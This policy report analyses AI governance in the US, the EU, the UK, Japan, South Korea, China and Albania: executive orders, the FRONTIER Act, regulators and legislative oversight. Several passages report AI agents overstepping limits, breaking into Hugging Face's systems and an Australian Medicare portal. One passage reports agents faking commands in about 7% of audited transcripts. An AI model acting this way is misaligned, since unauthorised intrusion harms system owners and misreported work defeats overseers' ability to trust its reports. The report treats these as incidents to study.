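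Trust that depends on how well a system works is a more useful goal than high trust. Researchers could measure this by comparing agencies' audited error rates with how much each agency's users trust it. If the public trusts an agency that wrongly refuses 10% of claims as much as one that wrongly refuses 2%, it has no reliable way to tell them apart.

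## How the United States organises AI policy

No federal statute makes one department responsible for regulating advanced AI in the United States. The president and a small group of advisers set most of the policy, mainly through executive orders and voluntary agreements with companies. An executive order, which is the president's instruction to the executive branch, can tell departments how to use their existing powers, but only Congress can give them new ones. A later president can also revoke an order. President Trump scrapped a Biden-era order on AI oversight on his first day back in office, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*.

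### The White House adviser

In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. The post did not need the Senate's approval and gave Sacks no power to make rules. His influence came from his access to the president and from orders that assigned tasks to the adviser. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the AI adviser and the president's science adviser to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules on AI.

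In May 2026, concerns about Anthropic's Mythos prompted the White House to prepare an order on the most capable models. Several companies planned to send executives to the signing on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it because he disliked the text, according to Fortune (2026). He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Sacks had blindsided White House staff, who believed he supported the order.

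Senior aides then persuaded Trump that the administration could not put the matter off indefinitely, two officials told WIRED for *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved a new version on the night of 1 June, and aides finished the wording the next morning. The main change cut the time the government would have to examine a model before its release from 90 days to 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). These accounts rely partly on unnamed officials and may overstate what Sacks did. But the change took under two weeks, and the president did not have to hold a hearing or invite public comment.

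### Voluntary testing and compulsory export controls

Trump signed the result, Executive Order 14409 (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), on 2 June. It tells agencies to improve their defences against cyberattacks and sets up a voluntary framework for testing models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

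News reports described this as 30 days before public release. The order's wording differs and could let the government see a model much earlier, because a company might share the model with selected partners weeks before the public can use it.

The order also says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can therefore decline to take part and still release its model. However, this sentence limits only that section, so a department can still restrict a model under another law.

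That same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. At the end of June the department lifted the controls but said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

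Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but these cut off Anthropic's American users as well. They also make the voluntary framework look less voluntary, because a company deciding whether to offer the NSA 30 days with its next model now knows that the government may be able to take the model off the market.

Military and intelligence agencies have separate instructions under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed in June and which tells them to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it also directs them to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. Agencies can waive this requirement for up to a year at a time, and report the waivers to the president's science and national security advisers. The memorandum came three months after the Defense Department labelled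 Anthropic a supply chain risk, and it gives other agencies a way to drop a supplier that insists on its own limits.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted executives of the leading AI companies, who signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A system deliberately designed to be loyal to one politician would pass such an assessment, because it would be working as intended. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, but it is not required to.

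Later that day Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* notes that the order applies the term to everything covered by the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition includes ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the term could apply to a program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment.

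The name has no legal effect by itself, and the order does not change any statutes. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). This could matter more than the name, because other laws borrow the current definition. If Congress accepted a narrower one, some rules might stop applying to software they now cover.

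On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. It is a coordinating body, meaning that it aligns the work of different departments, and he named four officials to lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. He is a lawyer who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and worked as a federal prosecutor.
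- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission.
- Emil Michael is the Defense Department's chief technology officer and argued its case in public against Anthropic.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce.

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump's post tasks it with keeping America ahead in AI and managing the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, so its report is due about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it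 will also examine how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how it could respond better "using existing authorities". A plan built on existing authorities would not need a vote in Congress, but after the June export controls it is hard to say how far those authorities extend.

In one way the Force is easier to hold to account than Sacks was. The Senate confirmed Clayton as director of national intelligence, and its committees can call him to testify, though the intelligence committees often meet in private. But Wiles did not need confirmation, and presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest aides do not have to testify.

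### Where the technical experts are

None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which has the government's main civilian team for testing advanced AI. The Biden administration set the team up as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff write voluntary guidance and test models that companies choose to share, but the center cannot delay a release, impose fines or require companies to submit models.

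Congress has never formally authorised the center (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so a Commerce Secretary could rename it again or close it. The draft bill FedScoop describes would put the center in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. This would make the center harder to abolish, but its guidelines would still be voluntary. The bill's drafters later split it into separate bills, none of which had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

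Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA in charge and gives the Commerce Department only a right to be consulted. There is a reasonable case for this choice, because the order is about models that can break into computer systems, and few organisations know more about that than the NSA. But the NSA's test is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the agency set the threshold sensibly or applied it fairly to rival companies. The NSA also exploits software flaws to spy, which gives it another use for early access to a model that finds them. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models but leaves the agencies to work out those limits with developers.

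### Washington and the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of frontier models, while Congress has not. In response to laws like these, Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A court has to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress has to override it, which is called preemption.

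Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The case against preemption is stronger when the federal rules are voluntary, because overriding a state's law would leave nothing binding in its place. States also have elected attorneys general, who do not answer to the president and can enforce a law that a federal department would rather not enforce.

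The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest AI models, is meant to satisfy both sides. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. But state attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal versions of these duties. States could also keep their rules on how their own agencies buy and use AI. This exception matters most for controlling officials, since a state could still require a person to approve every decision to refuse a benefit.

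### Speed against legal authority

The government can act quickly when the president decides. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them within a month. Congress has moved more slowly on the FRONTIER Act, which began as part of a draft in early June. In mid-September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was still hoping for a first hearing in November. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. If a newly released model were helping criminals attack hospitals, a legislature working at this pace could not stop it in time.

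Presidential attention also helps when departments disagree. Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce all have roles in Executive Order 14409, and only the White House can settle a dispute between them.

The disadvantage is that policy can change whenever the president changes his mind. Companies planned for one order in May and got another in June. They also cannot tell in advance which statute the government will use against them, or whether a court will accept that use. No one in this structure can easily tell the president that he is wrong, because he can dismiss Clayton, Michael and Kupor, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* he can dismiss Ferguson for any reason too.

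Congress may also learn little. The Force reports to the White House, the NSA's test is classified, and agencies send their waivers under the national security memorandum to presidential advisers. The members who questioned the export controls had to ask for their legal basis after the models had gone offline. A statute could require the government to send its reasons to Congress every time.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

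Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would make the largest developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and pay for independent reviews. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which could stop a company from releasing it, developing it further or even using it internally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it by making a fresh finding. A provisional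 order followed immediately by a final one could therefore restrict a model for 135 days before any renewal. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

This would be a remarkable power over private companies, and the definitions make it broader than it first appears. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. It defines an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary would therefore have to show only that the risk of a disaster existed, not that a disaster was about to happen. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might carry such a risk every day it is available.

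Suppose a company with a model like that refuses a military contract, and the president wants to punish it. He could press the Commerce Secretary, whom he can dismiss, to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could lose its main product for 45 days before the Secretary had to make a final finding. Other companies would notice the punishment even if a judge later ruled for the company.

The law would treat the government's own use of AI more leniently, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The Secretary could therefore suspend a company's model for a danger that would not count if it came from a lawful federal programme. The law would also do little to stop a leader from installing obedient AI throughout the state, the danger Forethought describes, because a member of that leader's own cabinet would have to order the suspension.

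In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". Supporters can point to its limits on the emergency power. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on the Secretary's use of the power. The bill would also make this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

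The exclusivity clause is the supporters' best answer, because the executive has already taken models off the market without such a law. If Commerce had restricted Anthropic's models on these grounds with the Act in force, it would have had to write down its finding, defend it and send it to Congress. Whether the bill enlarges executive power therefore depends partly on whether the June controls were legal. If they were, the Act would mostly attach conditions to a power Commerce already had; otherwise it would create that power. The courts may never rule on their legality, since the department lifted the controls within weeks.

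However, the clause depends on the reason the government gives, so an official could avoid the hearing by saying that the problem was foreign access to the model or an untrustworthy supplier. Judicial review may also be weaker than it looks, because appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, which deferred to the Defense Department when it upheld one of the two designations against Anthropic. Renewal could become routine, as it has for national emergencies. Limiting the number of renewals allowed without a vote in Congress would address this.

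The bill may change before a vote. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

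### A cabinet department with power to ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a much stronger regulator. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas), would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and enforce a ban on superintelligence. All advanced AI development would pause until the agency was running and had written its rules. A company that broke the ban would face dissolution, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

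A department would have its own legal basis and budget, and the Senate would vote as usual on whether to confirm its head. Congress would know whom to question, which is harder when four officials share responsibility and all have other jobs. An advisory board of experts would give the agency independent scientific advice. The sponsors compare the penalties they propose to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and this comparison is also their best defence of such a powerful agency. If superintelligence could help somebody overthrow the government, a possibility included in the sponsors' definition, then leaving it to private companies also puts democracy at risk.

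But the bill would give the executive far more discretion than the FRONTIER Act would. The ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether today's best models already qualify, and their judgement would determine whether a company may exist. The president would also control how long the pause lasted, because he could leave the agency without a head or delay its rules. Unlike an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the pause has no fixed expiry date.

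Much also depends on whether the ban on any "person or entity" developing superintelligence covers the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. If they are exempt, the law could leave the state as the only legal developer of the most powerful AI, which would greatly increase the danger of exclusive access that Forethought describes. If they are covered, the agency would have to police more powerful parts of the same executive branch, under a president who can dismiss its head.

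## How other governments organise AI policy

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China divide responsibility for AI among several bodies, whereas Sanders and Casar propose a single department for the United States. The five governments differ in how many regulators they use, whether those regulators also promote the AI industry, where the technical experts work and how closely the head of government is involved.

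### Five arrangements

The EU has the most detailed law, the AI Act of 2024, which splits enforcement between EU bodies and the 27 member states. The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose models. It also oversees AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and can fine them, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

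The UK has no general AI law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sets policy, and existing regulators in fields such as finance, medicine and data protection apply their own statutes to AI. The department's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but is not a regulator.

In Japan and South Korea, the head of government chairs the main coordinating body and ministries carry out most of the work. In China, commissions of the Communist Party set the direction for the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of chatbots, is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs.

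| | Who leads | Legal basis | Technical staff | Binding powers | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission, through its AI Office, with national authorities | AI Act (2024) | More than 140 staff in the AI Office, over 40 of them in its safety unit | AI Office can demand information and access to models, order changes and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover | European Parliament and EU courts; national authorities answer at home |
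| UK | Science secretary | Existing laws for each sector | More than 100 in the AI Security Institute | None for the institute; regulators use their existing powers | Parliament and the courts |
| Japan | Prime minister, who chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters | AI Promotion Act (2025) | A small AI Safety Institute inside a public IT agency | Government can investigate and advise, but the Act has no fines | Parliament |
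| South Korea | President, who chairs the national AI strategy council; the science ministry enforces the law | AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | An AI Safety Institute inside a state research institute | Ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Voters, for the president; National Assembly, for ministers |
| China | Party commissions, with the Cyberspace Administration and ministries | Cybersecurity and data laws, plus rules for particular services | Research institutes and standards bodies attached to ministries | Cyberspace Administration can require security checks before a public launch and suspend services | Party leadership |

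The EU entries describe the situation in late 2026. The other entries describe laws and bodies in place at the start of 2026, and the bodies' staffing in particular may have changed since.

### One regulator or many

Existing regulators know their own fields, whereas a new AI agency would have to learn about medicine, banking and policing all at once. But AI experts are scarce, and spreading them across a dozen agencies may leave each with too few. Cases that concern several regulators can also be missed. If a bank's chatbot offers women worse loans, the financial, data protection and equality regulators might each expect another to act. In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a single AI regulator.

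Setting up many authorities can take a long time, as the EU shows. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate theirs. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June, the tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine states with both of the required types of authority, 12 that were partly ready and six with none. In November, 16 states were still late, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian summary of a Politico report. Six of them, including Austria, Belgium and Hungary, had chosen no authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. These counts use different definitions, so they don't show exactly how fast states were catching up, but most had missed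 the deadline by more than a year.

The number of regulators does not seem to explain the delay. Newswav's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance* reports that Ireland appointed 15 authorities and was among the few states that were ready. Spain had set up a dedicated agency, AESIA, and both countries were among the first seven to establish a contact point. The delays also went beyond regulation. According to 72news.ru, Brussels postponed a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres because governments needed more time to finish their budgets. Slow national administration may therefore explain the delays better than reluctance to regulate.

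Some governments' failure to name a national authority has probably done less harm than it could have, because the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems until December 2027. Those rules cover many government uses, such as deciding claims for benefits. But Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that national authorities also share responsibility for enforcing the bans on harmful practices and the duty to label AI-generated content, which already apply. Where a government has named no authority, a person with a complaint about a banned practice or unlabelled content may have nobody in their own country to take it to.

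### Promoting AI and regulating it

A body that both promotes and regulates AI can learn from the companies it funds and weigh safety against growth without a dispute between ministries. But it may be too lenient with an industry it is supposed to promote. The EU's AI Office has both roles, and the European Commission lists six units in it, including one for regulation and compliance, one for safety and one for innovation.

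South Korea's science ministry also has both jobs. When the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year. This leniency is weak evidence for critics of combined ministries, although they would expect it, because legislators, not a ministry, made the EU's similar decision to delay its high-risk rules.

In China, ministries with different aims may have softened a rule on generative AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their generative AI training data. It issued the final rules that July with six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the science and industry ministries. The final rules required companies only to take effective measures to improve the quality of the data. The economic ministries may have brought about the change,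 but companies and academics had also criticised the draft, and the negotiations were secret.

Nuclear power provides better evidence because its regulators have a longer record. Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster concluded that the regulators had served the industry's interests instead of supervising it, and Japan created a separate regulator. Japan has again put promotion and oversight under the same headquarters for AI, though this may matter less while the headquarters has little power to regulate.

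### Where the technical experts work

Experts inside a regulator can use its legal powers to get what they need and to issue an order in response to a worrying test result. Companies may cooperate more readily with experts outside the regulator, who cannot punish them, and those experts may also be able to hire faster.

The UK built its capacity quickly. In 2023 the government created a taskforce with £100 million in funding, whose chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. Hogarth wrote that the department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, and by the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. But the institute needed the companies' consent, and Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies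 had still not given it early access.

The EU has had the opposite problem. Its AI Office has been able to require access to models since August 2026, but it has struggled to hire people to examine them. More than a year after opening, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has since become the adviser. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate that the work would probably need more than 150, and attributes the slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales.

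The European Commission plans to add about 40 enforcement staff during 2027 if the budget allows. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers them an initial one-year contract that can be extended to six years, which may not tempt many people away from well-paid jobs at AI companies. The Commission has also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

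The AI Office began using its powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office needs few people to send such requests but needs technical staff to check the replies.

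A regulator also has to know when something has gone wrong. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

### How close to the head of government

Besides settling disputes between departments, a head of government can get money for a new body, as the British taskforce showed. Japan also moved quickly. Its headquarters first met in September 2025, and the government adopted a national AI plan that December, despite a change of prime minister in October. The new prime minister inherited the headquarters because a statute had created it. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statute to protect it from a change of leader.

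South Korea shows the risk of relying on a leader to run AI policy, because its presidential AI council fared worse in a political crisis than its AI bill did. President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired the first version of the council, which started work in September 2024. He declared martial law that December, and the National Assembly impeached him on the 14th. Acting presidents ran the council until his successor relaunched it under a new name in September 2025. Meanwhile, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act only 12 days after the impeachment.

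Even with a powerful chair, an AI policy body is limited by weak laws. In January 2026 the Japanese government asked X, the social media company, to stop its Grok chatbot from making sexualised images of real people. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government could investigate and advise the company but not fine it. X restricted the feature, but other countries were also putting pressure on it, so it is hard to know whether Japan's request made a difference.

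Distance from political leaders helps when a regulator has to punish a powerful company or the government itself. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google. The Commission might hesitate to fine an American AI company during a trade dispute, whereas an independent agency would have less reason to.

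A country can also regulate companies without anyone supervising the government's most sensitive systems. The EU and South Korean laws both exempt AI used only for defence or national security. A council chaired by the president is unlikely to investigate a system that the president's office ordered.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include Diella, an AI system that had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reports that Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions for government contracts. The government did not explain what human oversight there would be.

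Diella is not legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and the president approved a cabinet list without Diella, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains. The decree instead made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". This makes it clear that he should answer for the system's mistakes, but it also gives him control over software meant to prevent corruption in his own government's contracts.

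Diella has done much less than Rama promised. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Diella was still a chatbot, and that there was no public evidence it made decisions independently. The article is mainly about an actor who sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice without her consent, which the government denies.

On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new system for centralised purchasing. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a file on each business so that companies would no longer have to collect papers for every bid (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. He said people would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,”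 “Gjoni” is created*. The new plan is safer than letting software award every contract, but much less ambitious.

Prosecutors have been investigating the agency that built Diella. Its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest in December 2025, Tirana Times (2025) reported. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged them with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). No one had been indicted, and the suspect tenders did not cover Diella's development.

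Even if the accusations prove false, software that cannot take a bribe will not stop corruption by itself. For example, if two companies bid €8 million and €10 million to build a road, an official who favours the more expensive one could require ten years' experience, knowing that the cheaper one has only eight. The software could then apply the rules correctly and still choose the company the official wanted.

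Albania's government also promised 83 AI assistants for members of parliament by the end of 2026. The assistants would suggest responses during debates, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. Members who relied on them would be taking advice from software supplied by the government they are supposed to oversee.

### The limits of comparing five governments

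Comparison can show that an arrangement is possible and reveal problems that other countries might face, but it cannot yet show which arrangement works best. Even with only two options each, the four design choices could combine in 16 ways, and this section covers only five governments. Slow hiring at the EU's AI Office might also be due to its pay scales, its contracts or the shortage of experts, and not to its place inside a regulator.

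Governments also choose their arrangements for reasons that affect the results. London already had many AI researchers, partly because Google DeepMind is based there. This made a technical institute both attractive and easier to staff, so a country with few researchers could copy the British design and get much less from it. Similarly, a government that badly wants a domestic AI industry may for that reason both set low fines and enforce the law gently.

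The EU's member states offer a better comparison because they had to apply the same law by the same deadline. Researchers could test whether states with one main regulator handle complaints faster than states with many, but they would need to allow for other differences, such as population. Five of the first seven countries with a contact point have fewer than three million people, so size may have mattered more than how they organised regulation. There will be more to compare after December 2027, when most of the high-risk rules begin to apply.

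## What legislatures can see and do

Few of the bodies that regulate AI companies can examine a government's own most sensitive systems, so much of that work falls to the legislature. It can hold hearings, demand documents, control spending, send in auditors, hire experts and change the law. In the United States, the majority party holds most of these powers, and the majority is about to change.

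The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives, with a few seats undecided, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Once the Democrats take over on 3 January 2027, they will be able to open investigations on their own, but they will need Republican votes to change the law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If every member votes, overriding President Trump's veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

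### Hearings

A hearing lets legislators question a person in public. It works less well when software made a decision, because the official in charge may be unable to explain why the software picked one person and not another.

Witnesses can also give answers that are accurate but unhelpful. In February 2026 Todd Lyons, then acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), told Congress that his department had no database that tracks US citizens. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers press DHS, ICE over Palantir surveillance tools* describes a letter in which Democratic members contrasted his answer with reports of software that links people's addresses, phones and other details across many datasets. An ICE agent had testified in court that one such tool, Elite, was "kind of like Google Maps" and could be wrong even when it showed high confidence. Lyons's answer and these reports could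 all be true, because software can assemble a profile on request without anyone keeping a single database. Members have to ask what the software can do, so they need some idea of how it works.

Lawmakers' discussions of AI sometimes range widely. At a House roundtable in April, members raised sexual deepfakes, energy use, the possible destruction of humanity and chatbots that handle government data, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

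AI could also make some of a legislature's questions easier to answer. A committee could run 500 old benefit claims through a model twice, changing only the applicants' names, whereas it can't ask an official to decide last year's cases again with one detail changed. The committee would need access to the system, and the agency would need to have kept the version it used at the time. Legislators would also still have someone to question, because the White House budget office's rules require a named official to accept the risk of each high-impact system.

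The majority party decides which witnesses appear before a committee. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee, still under Republican control, questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's dealings with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses chip exports, had been dropped from the witness list, as Hendrix and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

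### Demands for documents

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Under the current House rules, the chair of the Oversight Committee only has to consult the senior member of the other party before issuing one, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Members in the minority can usually only request records. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security more than a dozen times and received no records, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Empowered congressional Democrats gear up for battles over immigration and ICE oversight* (2026). After the election he gave the department a deadline of 4 January, the day after his party takes over.

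The Department of Homeland Security's surveillance technology will be one of the first subjects. Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats have written to 12 of the department's suppliers, including Palantir and Clearview AI, to ask about contracts, the handling of personal data and any agreements that keep the work secret. Ramirez says the department ignored ten of her inquiries. Biometric Update's *US House Democrats seek records from 12 DHS surveillance vendors* notes that investigators could then compare the companies' records with the department's. The companies' records are particularly useful for AI because they may include test results and design documents that the department never received.

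The White House can still delay, defy a subpoena or claim executive privilege, as Scripps News notes in *Can Democrats deliver on a promise to rein in ICE?* Executive privilege is a president's right to keep some communications confidential. If the White House defies a subpoena, the House can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which the president controls, or go to court. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, and he did not testify until June 2021, after the president he had served had left office. In two years, an agency could replace an AI model several times and delete the old versions' records.

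Companies can also be slow to answer legislatures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, House members asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August. OpenAI supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation with 16 questions, relying partly on an assessment by three outside researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the researchers did not establish when the company first knew what its agents were doing.

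In roughly 7% of the transcripts that researchers evaluated for the same assessment, agents had successfully faked some of the commands they appeared to run. The faking was small in scale, but it means that overseers cannot rely only on an AI agent's account of its own work. They also need a separate log that the agent cannot alter.

With reliable logs, AI could make documents easier to get as well as to read. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the executive's AI could send committees updates in real time, comply with subpoenas automatically or report abuses directly to Congress. Building such a system may be easier than getting it adopted, because a president who resists subpoenas would have no reason to install it unless a statute required it.

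### The Medicare breach

Australia's parliament had to investigate an AI incident that the government had failed to notice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

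| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
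| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer testifies to a parliamentary committee |
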